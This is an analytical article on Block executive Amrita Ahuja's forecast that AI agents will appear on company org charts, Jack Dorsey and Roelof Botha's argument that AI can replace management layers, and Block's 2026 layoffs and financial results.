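# Block's finance chief on AI agents in company org charts

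## What Ahuja said and what Fortune's headline added

Amrita Ahuja is the chief financial officer and chief operating officer of Block, an American payments company. On Tuesday 13 October 2026, at a conference that the business magazine Fortune held in Santa Barbara, California, she predicted that company org charts will come to list AI agents alongside units of staff. Fortune reported the remark the same day under a headline that added a second claim, that technology companies are reorganising themselves to justify what they spend on AI. The two claims are separate and need different evidence.

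Ahuja spoke on a panel at the Fortune Most Powerful Women Summit, held from 12 to 14 October under the theme "The New Blueprint for Power" (Fortune, 2026). Sheryl Estrada, a senior finance writer at the magazine, moderated the panel and published an account of it two days later. Her article, *Block, Amazon, Synopsys and Cloudflare are rethinking how work gets done* (Estrada, 2026), lists the other speakers as Shelagh Glaser, chief financial officer of the chip-design software company Synopsys; Michelle Zatlyn, co-founder and president of Cloudflare, which provides web infrastructure and security; and Heather Zorn, a vice president at Amazon. With two finance chiefs among the four speakers, much of the talk was predictably about cost.

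Block owns three well-known products, described in CFO Brew's *Block aims for financial ubiquity*: Square, which shops use to take payments; Cash App, which people use to send each other money and invest; and Afterpay, a buy-now-pay-later service. Co-founder Jack Dorsey runs the company as "Block Head", its equivalent of chief executive, according to Block's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Ahuja has been finance chief since January 2019 and operating chief since February 2023, and VectorShift's *Amrita Ahuja* lists a third post, People Lead, from September 2025. She oversees the finance, legal and people functions, according to Block's *Leadership* page. She is therefore responsible for both Block's AI spending and its staffing, so she is well placed to know how the two are related but also has a good deal to defend.

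### Org charts, work charts and AI agents

An org chart (organisational chart) is a diagram of a company's units and posts that shows who reports to whom. Boxes stand for people or departments, lines connect each box to its supervisor above, and height on the page usually shows rank. Employees use it to find out whose approval they need or who is responsible for a piece of work when it goes wrong, but they learn almost nothing from it about how the work gets done.

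An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks of several steps by itself, using tools and accounts that people have given it, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent handling refunds might look up an order, check it against the company's rules, send the money back and write to the customer. Putting an agent on an org chart would mean, at the least, giving it a box and a line to a person who is responsible for it.

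The phrase "work chart" in Ahuja's quoted remark most likely comes from Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025). Microsoft argued there that companies have until now grouped people by expertise, with finance in one place and engineering in another. If anyone can get expertise on demand from software, Microsoft reasoned, that grouping loses much of its purpose, and a company could assemble a team around a goal and dissolve it afterwards, as film producers do with a crew. Microsoft called this arrangement a "Work Chart" and suggested that it may replace the traditional org chart. Asha Sharma of Microsoft later repeated the phrase in an interview with Lenny's Newsletter, predicting a society in which "org charts become work charts" and agents outnumber the people in a company. ServiceNow has also used it to contrast a diagram of who is in charge with one of how work moves. Both companies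 sell tools for building agents, so the phrase is partly sales language.

Entrepreneur's *How This Standard Business Practice Is Actually Holding Your Company Back* defines a work chart as a diagram of an organisation's work, tasks and output, "whether executed by a human or an algorithm". Unlike an org chart, which starts with posts and makes an agent look out of place, a work chart starts with tasks and shows who or what does each one. It can therefore include both people and agents without anyone having to decide what rank an agent holds.

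Ahuja probably didn't mean all this. The chart she described still has "units", which Microsoft expects a work chart to do away with. "Work chart" and "org chart" also sound almost alike, and she was speaking on a stage, so she may have misspoken or the transcript may be wrong. Fortune's reporter, paraphrasing her, wrote "organizational charts". The safest reading of her forecast is that companies will add agents to their ordinary charts.

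### The forecast in her own words

*Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) contains the fullest quotation. Ahuja began with "Where things are headed", then interrupted herself to say that she had "already heard about a couple companies doing this, so we're on the frontier". She then predicted that the chart a company publishes will include "not only units, but agents".

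Only the interruption describes the present, and it is weak evidence. It is second-hand, and Ahuja named nobody and mentioned only "a couple" of companies. She did not say that Block is one of them, and people do not normally say they have "heard about" something their own employer does. The "we" on the frontier could mean Block or business in general. Her prediction has no date and no share of companies, so it would probably count as correct if a few more firms listed an agent or two. She also did not say whether an agent on the chart would report to a person, belong to a team as a shared tool does, or have other agents beneath it.

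Two weeks earlier, another Fortune article, *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026), described a much more ambitious idea. Paul Cheek, a professor at MIT, wants the chart to record which employees and agents have access to which systems, who may spend from which budget, and whom to consult on which project. It would change as a company adds and retires agents, or as agents build other agents. Cheek has made a prototype but told Stoller that he had not yet found a company using such a chart. This does not contradict Ahuja. A company can add a box with an agent's name in an afternoon, whereas Cheek's version needs a live record of permissions and spending authority across the whole firm. Together, the two accounts suggest that any companies that had put agents on their charts by the autumn of 2026 had probably done so in the simpler way.

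The rest of Ahuja's remark was about maintaining agents. "Those agents, not too dissimilar to humans, need to be developed over time," she said; they need more context and information, and they "need to understand their goals, and those may change". In practice, people do much of this developing, though her wording makes agents sound like junior staff. Someone has to write the agent's instructions, connect it to the right documents and systems, check what it produces, and revise all of this when the business's needs change. In Rogelberg's paraphrase, too, workers "will be responsible for both training and deploying these agents". In 2025, Microsoft had similarly advised companies to "hire" digital employees, bring them in as they would any team member, assign them responsibilities and measure their performance.

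Ahuja's remarks suggest a sensible argument for listing agents on an org chart, although she did not spell it out. If an agent needs regular attention, someone must be responsible for providing it, and a company uses its chart to record who is responsible for what. This argument does not require comparing agents with humans, since a company also keeps track of who maintains its payroll system without thinking of the system as a colleague. Her remarks therefore give more support to the view that agents need an owner than to the view that they belong among the staff.

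Zatlyn used stronger language on the same panel. She said Cloudflare now hires "both employees and agents" and described agents as an extension of the team. She is Cloudflare's president and was speaking about her own company, so her remarks are better evidence of how executives have begun to talk than Ahuja's hearsay. They are not evidence that agents appear on org charts, because a company can talk about hiring an agent without putting it on a chart.

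Ahuja had been saying for months that other companies would follow Block. In March, soon after Block's layoffs, she told Fortune (2026) that the turn to AI "is absolutely where the world is headed", though she allowed that companies would move at different speeds. The October forecast is a more specific version of the same view. Block also has a product that fits it. In July the company released Buzz, an open-source workspace. PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) reported that AI agents join Buzz as members and that every action they take is logged under their own identity. Ahuja may still be right, but a future in which agents count as members of the organisation would suit Block, so her word alone should carry less weight.

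### Where "justify" comes from

The headline on Rogelberg's article attributes its whole content to the "Block CFO", including the part about spending, but none of the article's quotations from Ahuja mention justifying AI spending. The reporter used the word "justify" when writing that Ahuja "predicts many of these changes needed to justify all this spending" will involve displacement of workers and new ways for employees to learn to use AI. Ahuja may have said something similar on stage, but the article does not quote it.

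The different parts of the article also disagree about whether agents are on company charts yet.

| Wording | Are agents on charts already? | Link with AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja, quoted: "a couple companies doing this" | Yes, at a couple of companies she had heard about | None |
| Reporter's paraphrase: she expects "more companies" to do it | Some, by implication | Changes "needed to justify all this spending" |
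| Headline: agents "could start appearing" | No, by implication | Companies restructure "to justify AI spending" |
| Title in the browser tab: agents "could appear more" | Some, by implication | Companies "work to justify AI spending" |
| Photo caption: agents "have begun to appear" | Yes | None |

The browser title is closest to what Ahuja said about timing. The differences are small and common in news pages, but they affect what a reader would conclude. She had heard of companies already listing agents in their org charts, so the headline understates how far this has gone, and someone who saw only the headline would think it had not begun. The caption presents what she had heard as fact, which would lead someone who read nothing else to think the practice is established.

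The difference over spending matters more, partly because "justify" can mean two things. A company might have to change how it works before AI saves it any money, just as a factory has to rearrange its floor before a new machine is useful. Or a company might have spent heavily on AI with little to show for it, and cut staff or redraw its org chart so that it can point to savings. Rogelberg's sentence about "changes needed" fits the first meaning. The headline, with companies overhauling their structures "to justify AI spending", allows the second, less flattering one, and it makes a claim about motive that nobody on the panel is quoted as making.

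It is also unclear whose spending is in question. Rogelberg introduced the subject with a figure for AI investment, expected to pass $730 billion in 2026, and linked it to a Reuters report on technology companies borrowing to expand their cloud businesses. Block is mainly a customer for AI models. Both kinds of company have to show a return, but they have spent different sums on different things, and a smaller workforce at Block does not help pay for another company's data centres.

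Ahuja had connected staff savings with AI spending before. Morgan (2026), in *Block CFO Defends Job Cuts Due to AI Adaptation*, quoted her at a Wall Street Journal event for finance chiefs on 24 March. Speaking of productivity gains, she said that Block could "reinvest those gains" in AI infrastructure and in tokens, the small units of text used to meter and bill AI use. She was describing gains that help pay for AI, whereas Fortune's headline presents the reorganisation as a result of the AI bill. Both could be true, since savings on staff could pay for AI while its cost added to the pressure to save. But the March quotation shows only that she saw the savings and the spending as parts of one budget.

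In October, Ahuja came closest to the headline when she said, also in Estrada's paraphrase, that much of the industry is still weighing AI costs against personnel savings. If so, those companies do not yet know whether the spending has paid off.

### "The human at the center"

Estrada's article includes remarks from the panel that Rogelberg's does not. Ahuja said Block's leaders had thought about "fundamentally refactoring how we operate as a company", using a programmers' term for reorganising code without changing what it does. She said that even after such a change, "you absolutely need the human at the center". In Estrada's paraphrase, every function still needs people who build things, set goals and decide on strategy, but no longer needs anyone whose job is to pass information along or to check work before it reaches the actual reviewer.

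So the reassurance covers only some jobs. People who relay and pre-check make up a large part of an org chart, because many of its lines exist to carry information up and decisions down. Block had by then cut its workforce by 40% and removed layers of management. Taken with the forecast about agents, the remark implies that the chart will gain agents and lose people in these roles.

Ahuja said that between the start and middle of the year, Block's engineers improved their "code review changes" by 150%, and employees who are not engineers improved by 60%. She said about 15% of code changes are now almost fully automated, with "only a human in the loop at the end for the final decision". The first two figures are hard to interpret, since the phrase could refer to changes written, reviewed or accepted, and more changes need not mean better products. Ahuja in effect acknowledged this when she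 said Block is still refining "timed customer value", a measure meant to trace a code change through to a feature, a customer's use of it and the resulting value. The 15% figure is clearer, but it is slightly at odds with her slogan, because the human in those changes is at the end of the process, not at its centre.

Fortune's claim that companies are restructuring because of what they spend on AI should be checked against company accounts, the timing of job cuts and what executives have told investors. Ahuja predicts that companies will list AI agents on their org charts. That prediction should be judged by how many companies already do so and whether listing agents changes how people and agents work.

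## The argument that AI can replace management layers

Block's own theory of how AI should change a company's structure goes much further than adding agents to an org chart. Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, set it out in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, which Sequoia published on 31 March 2026. They argue that companies have layers of managers mainly because people can pass information to only a few others at a time. They say AI can now carry that information, so companies can remove most of the layers.

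Botha is also Block's lead independent director, according to People Matters. The essay appeared nearly five weeks after Block announced its layoffs, which the board had backed. Its two authors were therefore explaining a change they had already committed the company to.

### Why hierarchies have layers

The argument starts from the number of people one leader can manage well, which Dorsey and Botha put at between three and eight. This number, called the span of control, determines how many layers an organisation needs. Their first example is the Roman army, where one man led the eight soldiers who shared a tent and a centurion led ten such groups. After Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers created a staff of officers to plan and to pass information between units, which Dorsey and Botha regard as the first middle management. American railroads later borrowed the system from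 the military. In the mid-1850s, Daniel McCallum of the New York and Erie Railroad drew what they call the first organisational chart, for a line of more than 500 miles.

In this account, managers at each layer collect news from the people below, summarise it for the person above and bring decisions back down. Giving each manager fewer people to oversee keeps the job manageable but adds layers, and every added layer slows the information. Dorsey and Botha see two thousand years of new organisational forms as attempts to escape this trade-off.

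Block has about 6,000 employees left, and the number of levels it needs below the chief executive depends on the span, meaning how many direct reports each manager has. With a span of eight, the first four levels hold 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 people. Including the chief executive, that makes 4,681, so a company of 6,000 needs a fifth level. With a span of 20, three levels are enough, because they can hold 20, 400 and 8,000 people. Everyone except the chief executive has one manager, so the number of managers is roughly 5,999 divided by the span.

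| People reporting to each manager | Levels below the chief executive | Managers, including the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | about 2,000 |
| 8 | 5 | about 750 |
| 20 | 3 | about 300 |
| 5,999 | 1 | 1 |

Increasing each manager's direct reports from 8 to 20 removes two levels and about 450 managers. A real company is less evenly structured and would probably need more levels.

The last row shows Dorsey's ideal, in which all 6,000 people at Block report directly to him. In a Sequoia podcast interview, *Jack Dorsey*, he said that at most about five people stood between him and anyone else at the company, and that he wanted two or three by the end of the year. This year's target is less radical than it sounds, because nine direct reports per manager would be enough with three people in between, or 18 with two.

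The supposed limit of eight people per manager is also less strict than the argument requires. By the essay's own figures, Roman commanders led groups of eight, ten, six and ten, so two of the four exceeded the limit. *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026) reports that Meta's AI team has 50 employees for each manager. The number of people a manager can handle evidently depends on the work and on how much help those people need. Companies can also give each manager more people without a new system for carrying information, so a flatter Block would not by itself show that AI had replaced the missing managers.

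### The proposed company

Block's staff work remotely, and almost everything they do leaves a record in messages, code, documents or recorded meetings. Dorsey and Botha want an AI system to turn these records into a "company world model", a constantly updated picture of what people are building, what is holding them up and where the company's resources are going. Anyone at Block could then ask the system for the information that managers in an ordinary company gather from their teams and pass upwards. Dorsey suggested to Sequoia that even board members could question it directly and keep their quarterly meetings for larger decisions.

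A customer world model would do something similar for the people and businesses that use Block's products. It would draw on their transactions, since Block sees buyers through Cash App and sellers through Square. Dorsey and Botha trust this record of what people did more than surveys, in which people may lie about what they want.

The rest of the design uses these models to decide what to offer customers. Block's basic services, such as payments, lending and payroll, become "capabilities", which an "intelligence layer" combines to suit each customer. If a restaurant were heading into a slow season, for example, the intelligence layer would detect the pattern, put together a short-term loan with suitable repayments and offer it through an interface such as Square before the owner went looking for one. If Block lacked a capability that a customer needed, that capability would go on the list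 of things to build next. Product managers now draw up that list largely by judging what customers will want, so the design takes work from them as well as from people who manage staff.

It leaves three roles for people:

- An individual contributor builds or runs one part of the system, with the world model supplying the background that a manager used to give.
- A directly responsible individual (DRI) owns a problem and its results. One might spend 90 days on why a certain group of merchants is leaving, with authority to take people from several teams.
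- A player-coach helps other people get better at their work while still doing such work personally.

Much of this does not exist yet. Dorsey and Botha write that Block is in the early stages and that parts of the change "will likely break before they work". The restaurant loan depends on the world models being able to predict what will happen. Dorsey told Sequoia that getting them to do this was still "very much a research bet", though he expected it to succeed.

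### The rest of a manager's job

Even a perfect world model would make management layers unnecessary only if their main purpose were to carry information. Managers also make judgements, settle disputes, develop their staff and answer for results. Dorsey and Botha reassign most of this work. Player-coaches develop people, and DRIs set strategy and answer for customer outcomes. The people closest to the work still handle ethical decisions, new situations and choices where a mistake could ruin the company.

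It is less clear who would settle disputes. Suppose one DRI wants the lending engineers to work on merchant departures while another wants them for a problem in Cash App, and each has full authority to take them. In most companies, a shared boss would decide. In their essay, Dorsey and Botha leave priorities to the DRIs but don't say who decides when the DRIs disagree. The question would presumably go to Dorsey or his leadership team, so a decision would again have to travel up and down a chain. They also don't explain who would set pay or dismiss someone.

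The player-coach role looks much like a manager's. Dorsey told Sequoia that contributors and DRIs report to player-coaches today, but that he expects coaching to become an assignment with no reporting line. Fewer status meetings would give player-coaches more time for people, though they would spend some of it writing code. If each could still look after only eight people, Block would need about 750 of them, as many as in the conventional hierarchy above. The essay's promise to remove the "permanent" middle management layer would be easier to keep if the same people could continue under a different job description.

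Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, offers a way to work out how far spans could grow. Farach, who works at Microsoft, divides the share of a manager's time that each employee takes into two parts. AI can shrink the routine part, but some important decisions still need a person. The total is

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

where c₀ is the share of time each employee takes without AI, f is the part that AI cannot remove, K is the amount of AI in use and γ is how effectively it saves time. A manager can supervise at most 1/c people. If each employee takes an eighth of a manager's time, the span is eight. If a twentieth has to remain whatever the software does, more AI can push the span towards 20 but never past it, and a company of 6,000 will always need about 300 managers.

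Spans can grow without limit only if f is zero. For all of Block to report to Dorsey, f would have to be almost zero, because he could give each person only 20 minutes in a working year of 2,000 hours. Farach has not measured f at any company, so the model cannot show that Dorsey is wrong. Under the model, though, he is right only if hardly any of the attention employees need from a boss has to come from a person.

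The milder claim that AI reduces the number of layers has better support. Farach cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public companies, which cut management layers after adopting AI. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI makes the best hierarchy shallower or leaves it unchanged, and the pressure to replace people can be greatest in the middle. Neither result implies that the layers will disappear.

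AI could even have the opposite effect, depending on where a company uses it. In *Organization Design for Complex Worlds*, Libgober (2026) starts from Dorsey's post announcing the layoffs and models a headquarters that can track only so much of what its workers do. Large teams give headquarters less to track, but they make it harder for each worker to adapt to the task at hand. If AI increases how much headquarters can track, smaller teams work best, which fits Dorsey's expectation. But if AI simplifies the work itself, it mostly removes the big, shared problems that headquarters was already tracking. More of the remaining problems are then scattered and local, and larger teams handle those better. Libgober finds that similar reasoning applies to adding layers. Block is attempting both changes, with a world model for coordination and AI tools for the people doing the work, so Libgober's model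 gives no clear prediction for Block's structure.

Managers may also be useful during the change. In The Economist's *Bonfire of the middle managers*, Raffaella Sadun of Harvard Business School notes that good middle managers get more staff to take up training, especially where companies are trying to persuade staff to use AI. A company that removes its managers first may therefore find the new system harder to introduce. A commentator in Fortune (2026) expects the pyramid to disappear but middle managers to survive, with more time for judgement once AI relays information for them. Dorsey and Botha propose a similar role for player-coaches, though they would drop the manager title.

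### Spotify, Zappos and Valve

Dorsey and Botha discuss three other companies that tried to do without conventional management. Spotify organised its staff into small teams that mixed specialisms. Zappos, an online shoe retailer, abolished management titles under a system called holacracy, and the games company Valve had no formal hierarchy. According to the essay, Spotify moved back towards ordinary management as it grew, Zappos lost many employees, and Valve's approach proved hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha conclude that these companies lacked a technology that could do what managers do with information.

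Lin (2026), in *AI Organizations Without Managers*, largely agrees. Lin reports that about 18% of Zappos's employees left when it introduced holacracy across the company. Lin thinks the work of coordination had moved from managers into long meetings and negotiations over procedure. If AI could do that work, the next such experiment might go better. Even so, Lin thinks hierarchy still suits some fields, including traditional banking operations, which are close to Block's business of issuing cards and making loans.

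The same failures may have another explanation. Carlo Torniai points out in *Intelligence Over Hierarchy* that a hierarchy also lets people know who decides, where they stand and how they can advance. If employees left Zappos because they missed this, a better information system would not have kept them. Brian Halligan, who interviewed Dorsey and Botha for Sequoia, abolished titles and org charts at the software company HubSpot, then brought them back after about nine months because the staff disliked the idea so much. He now thinks he lacked an intelligent system to help with decisions, but his account of the staff's reaction sounds more like a problem of status or certainty than of missing information.

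None of these companies had a working world model, so their failures cannot show whether one would have saved them. A third possibility is that hierarchy changes form. Romme (2019) argued that when formal ranks of authority become simpler, ladders of responsibility tend to develop in their place. A DRI who gathers a team for 90 days and answers for its results would be an example. People would still answer to one another, but the arrangement would change too often for an ordinary org chart to stay accurate.

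### Who controls the model

John Cutler objects in *TBM 414* that Dorsey explains how AI could make a company easier to understand but says little about who would then hold power. A system that lets everyone see how the company works also lets its owners see what everyone is doing. Cutler contrasts Dorsey and Botha's essay with Haier, the Chinese appliance maker, which they mention only as an earlier attempt that lacked the right technology. He argues that Haier has a stated purpose for its structure, which is to give more autonomy to employees, who are accountable for the value they create. Dorsey and Botha promise faster decisions and clearer information but don't say whom these should serve.

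Torniai's questions are more practical. Who checks the model if its priorities drift, and how does a DRI challenge one of its recommendations?

Dorsey and Botha partly answered these concerns in the Sequoia interview, although they were not replying to either critic. Both rejected Halligan's suggestion that AI would make most of the decisions under their plan. Botha said the management team would help decide what to aim for, such as growth or gross profit per employee. AI would then communicate those aims, and people at the edges would correct the system's course. Management would therefore keep the power to set goals, which answers Cutler's question but does little to ease the worry behind it. Torniai's questions about checking and challenging the model remain open.

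Another weakness is that the records may be unreliable. Botha told Halligan that the system would provide "ground truth", free of office politics. The essay makes a reasonable case for trusting payments, but that case covers only the customer world model. The company world model depends largely on what employees write, and they can slant a project update as easily as a report to the boss. They have more reason to do so if they know that the system reads everything. A manager who knows the team may notice, but the people expected to correct the model would get much of their own understanding of the company from it.

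### AI at the centre, or agents on the chart

Dorsey and Ahuja agree about dropping the relay jobs, but their descriptions of what comes next are harder to reconcile. Dorsey told Sequoia that the company's AI sits "in the center", with people around the edge. Six months after the essay, Ahuja used a slogan that put the human in the center instead. The two views may conflict less than they seem to, since Dorsey was describing how information flows and Ahuja was probably describing who matters and who decides.

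The difference in structure is more serious. Ahuja's chart keeps units and adds agents to them, so it still needs boxes and someone responsible for each. Dorsey and Botha propose one system that coordinates everybody, which would have no obvious place on such a chart because it would do much of the work that the chart's lines now represent. Their three roles are all for people, and when Dorsey spoke of agents to Sequoia, he meant tools that let one contributor do the work of a team. Buzz, with its agent members, is closer to Ahuja's version. By the essay's standards, though, adding agents to an existing chart looks like giving every employee an AI assistant, which Dorsey and Botha say makes the old structure only "slightly better".

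Ahuja may be describing an earlier stage, since Block still has layers and reporting lines, and therefore a chart on which to put agents. But the world model should leave each manager with less to keep track of, while every agent added to the chart gives somebody more. Besides the upkeep Ahuja described, a person who supervises several agents may have to monitor each one, as Farach notes. A manager with eight employees and eight agents has 16 to supervise, so unless agents need far less attention than people do, the company will need more supervisors.

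## Block's job cuts and its results since

Block began reorganising two years before Dorsey and Botha published their theory. By November 2026 it had reported three quarters of results since announcing it would cut about 40% of its staff. Gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what was sold) has kept growing by more than 20% a year, and Block's preferred measure of operating profit has nearly doubled. Most of that improvement came from lending, which was already growing fast before the cut.

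### The cut and the reasons for it

Until 2024, Square and Cash App had separate organisations inside Block. Block then regrouped its staff by function, so that one engineering department, for example, could serve every product. At an investor event in November 2025, Block (2025) called this change "a key driver" of its progress on efficiency since 2022 and said it saw room for more savings.

The layoffs followed three months later, on 26 February 2026. Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) announced a reduction "from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000". Dorsey's main reason was that "a significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more". He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year.

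Dorsey also promised "extreme focus" on four things that Block would build. A company that narrows its plans needs fewer people, whatever tools they use. He did not say how many jobs were cut because AI could do the work and how many because Block no longer wanted it done.

A week later, Ahuja called the decision "a two-year journey" in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). She said leaders across the company drew up their own plans, without a percentage target. The plans had to protect the reliability of Block's systems, its legal compliance and its planned new products. Most of her evidence that smaller teams could cope was about software. Block's engineers had been using goose, an AI agent the company built, for about 18 months, and output per engineer had risen by 40% since September. A model for judging loan risk that would once have taken a full quarter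 to build had taken a fraction of that time.

That evidence alone would not justify so large a cut. If each engineer produces 40% more, 71% of the engineers (1/1.4) can produce the same output, which would allow a cut of 29%. The figure also doesn't cover staff in other departments. Block seems to have based the cut on what it expected AI to be able to do soon. Ahuja came close to saying this when she explained that the alternative was a series of smaller cuts as the technology improved. The leaders preferred one "bold, decisive" change, partly for morale. Ahuja also accepted that the people who stayed would have more work in the near term.

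Block's shares rose by almost 20% after the announcement. It's hard to know how much of the gain was due to the layoffs, because on the same day Block reported a 24% rise in quarterly gross profit and raised its forecast for 2026. Investors also had reason to welcome a smaller wage bill whether or not they believed the explanation about AI.

### Results up to November

The first four quarters in the table below come from Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The latest figures come from SmartArena's *Block* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026), which summarised the results Block published on 3 November. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

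| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 2,662 | 2,872 | 2,909 | 3,166 | 3,240 |
| Growth on a year earlier | 18% | 24% | 27% | 25% | 22% |
| Adjusted operating income | 480 | 588 | 728 | 864 | 923 |
| Legal, restructuring and similar charges | 21 | 54 | 743 | 365 | 435 |
| Net income | 462 | 116 | −309 | 89 | 566 |

Adjusted operating income, Block's own measure of the profit from running its business, rose by 92% between the two third quarters. The measure leaves out restructuring costs, money set aside for legal cases and some costs of past acquisitions.

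Operating income under standard accounting rules probably rose much less. In the second quarter it was $417 million below the adjusted figure. The charges in the table account for $365 million of that gap, and smaller items for the other $52 million. If those smaller items were about the same in the third quarter, operating income was roughly $435 million, about 7% more than the $409 million of a year earlier.

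Net income rose by $104 million, helped by Block's bitcoin holdings. Block recorded a gain of about $230 million on its bitcoin in the third quarter, up from $60 million a year earlier, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). Without the extra $170 million, net income would probably have fallen.

商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of an Observer article, put the cost of restructuring at about $495 million. Block's charges for the three quarters of 2026 total $1.54 billion, so about $1 billion or more came from causes other than the restructuring. 24/7 Wall St. noted that legal matters made up most of the third-quarter charge.

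At least one of Block's legal problems is older than the layoffs. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a section of one of the company's filings, describes talks with state attorneys general in which terms had been proposed by December 2024. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Stipulated General Judgment and Money Award* (July 2026) concerns an investigation of Cash App by a group of attorneys general. Block would have faced these matters whether it had 10,000 employees or 6,000. It is therefore reasonable for the adjusted figure to exclude the legal costs, but it also excludes severance and other reorganisation costs, which makes the reorganisation look better than it should.

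### How much came from lending

Adjusted operating income grew by $443 million between the two third quarters. One of the large items behind that change was losses on transactions, loans and other money that customers owe Block. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, reported that these losses rose by 65.6% to $601.7 million, which implies about $363 million a year earlier. We can use that figure to work out roughly where the growth came from. Amounts are again in millions of dollars, and the row for other costs is the remainder.

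| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Effect on adjusted operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 2,662 | 3,240 | +578 |
| Losses on loans and transactions | 363 | 602 | −239 |
| All other costs in the measure | 1,819 | 1,715 | +104 |
| Adjusted operating income | 480 | 923 | +443 |

Lower costs accounted for $104 million of the improvement, a little under a quarter. The rest came from the increase in gross profit, minus the increase in losses. Other costs fell by only about 6%, although Block had about 40% fewer employees.

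The saving on staff was probably larger than $104 million, because Block was spending more elsewhere. Its sales and marketing costs, for example, had risen by 21% in the second quarter. Product development, which includes much of engineers' pay, cost $636 million in the third quarter, according to 商傳媒. That was 11%, or nearly $80 million, less than a year before, but the fall was far short of 40%. The departing staff may have cost less than average or worked mostly in other departments. Higher spending on AI could also have used up part of the saving.

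Most of the increase in gross profit came from lending. In the second quarter, for which Block published a breakdown, gross profit rose $629 million from a year earlier. The category that includes Cash App's loans accounted for $387 million of the increase, or 62%. In the third quarter, Block's consumer lending grew by 40% to $19 billion, and 24/7 Wall St. attributed the rise in adjusted operating income "almost entirely" to Cash App's lending business.

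Block's lending growth was accelerating well before the layoffs. It rose from 32% year on year in the first quarter of 2025 to 69% in the fourth, reached 82% in the quarter when Block announced the cut, and has slowed since. The smaller workforce can't have started this growth. It may have helped sustain it, since Block kept lending more with far fewer people, and faster work on risk models was one of the benefits Ahuja had described. But a lender with good demand can also expand without many more staff, because software approves most small loans of this kind.

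Lending growth also carries a risk that will take time to show. Loan losses rose 99% in the second quarter while lending rose 59%, and 66% in the third while lending rose 40%. Block attributed the second-quarter rise mainly to growth in loan volumes and described loss rates on Cash App's short-term loans as healthy. Ahuja told Shaju and Srivastava in November that repayment remained strong. If she is right, the losses are an ordinary cost of a profitable business, but some of Block's 2026 profit will look less impressive if borrowers begin to struggle.

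Analysts had other doubts in the summer. EMARKETER's *Block views Neighborhoods as its next growth driver, per Q2 2026 earnings* (2026) pointed to Block's weak bitcoin business and its forecast of slower gross profit growth. Block had expected 18% growth for the third quarter and achieved 22%. Its shares rose 15.3% on 4 November, when the wider American market rose 1.6%. Growth has still slowed for two quarters running, and the company forecasts about 15% for 2027.

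### Code changes, features and incidents

If AI is the reason Block can manage with 6,000 people, its effect should show more directly in their work than in profits. Block's most quoted figure is the number of changes each engineer makes to the code running its products. PYMNTS's *Block’s AI Overhaul Starts Showing Up in Results* reported in August that this number had risen 150% since the beginning of the year, and Ahuja used the same percentage at the October conference.

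Engineers had already reached that level in the spring. The shareholder letter in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in May, reported that code changes per engineer were "up over 2.5x compared to January" by mid-April. A 150% rise is 2.5 times the original number, so the two figures match. Nearly all of the gain by midyear apparently came in the first three and a half months of the year, when Block made its job cuts.

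A layoff can raise an average like this without making anyone faster. If 100 engineers make 1,000 changes a month and the company dismisses 40 who made only 250 of them, the remaining 60 still make 750. Changes per engineer rise by 25%, from 10 to 12.5. Managers, planning specialists and people who mostly review others' work all make few changes, and Block wanted fewer of these sorts of jobs. But this effect could hardly account for the whole 150% increase, because the remaining 60 would have had to make more changes than the original 100 did.

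The total number of changes matters more to customers than the average per engineer. If Block cut its engineers by the same 40% as everyone else, a 150% rise in changes per engineer would mean a 50% rise in the total, which would still be impressive for a smaller team. But a corrected spelling mistake and a new way of detecting fraud each count as one change. AI tools may also encourage engineers to split a large piece of work into several small changes, which would raise the count without adding anything to the product.

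The 60% rise for employees who are not engineers could represent a small amount of work, because people in finance or customer support normally make few changes to production code, and Ahuja gave no starting number. The work may still be useful if it lets someone in support fix a confusing message without waiting for an engineer.

Finished features are closer to what customers see. Square released 130 of them in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as in the first half of 2025. However, Block decides what counts as a feature, and two of those six months came before the layoffs. Square's business improved by much less. The value of the payments it handled grew by 13% in both the first and second quarters of 2026, compared with 10% to 12% in the last three quarters of 2025. Block credited new salespeople and partner companies for part of this growth. It kept adding salespeople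 in the quarter when it announced more than 4,000 departures.

Block also reports that changes to production code caused problems over 70% less often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and over 40% less often than in the last quarter of 2025. Together, those percentages imply that the rate had already halved by the end of 2025. Block credits both AI and a wider effort on reliability. It started using goose in 2024, so both could have contributed before the layoffs. Only the later part of the improvement could be due to the smaller team, although Block says the rate continued to fall in the two months after the cut.

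This is good evidence against the fear that Block's systems would soon start to fail. But the figure is a rate per change, so many small, harmless changes would lower it. It also doesn't measure how serious the remaining incidents were.

### Gross profit per employee

Ahuja prefers to judge Block by a broader number, gross profit per employee. Estrada (2026), in *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’*, put it at about $500,000 in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. It would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets.

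The figures are consistent with Block's accounts. In 2025 it made $10.36 billion in gross profit with a little over 10,000 employees, or about $1 million per employee. In November it forecast gross profit of $12.63 billion for 2026, or about $2.1 million per employee with a staff of 6,000.

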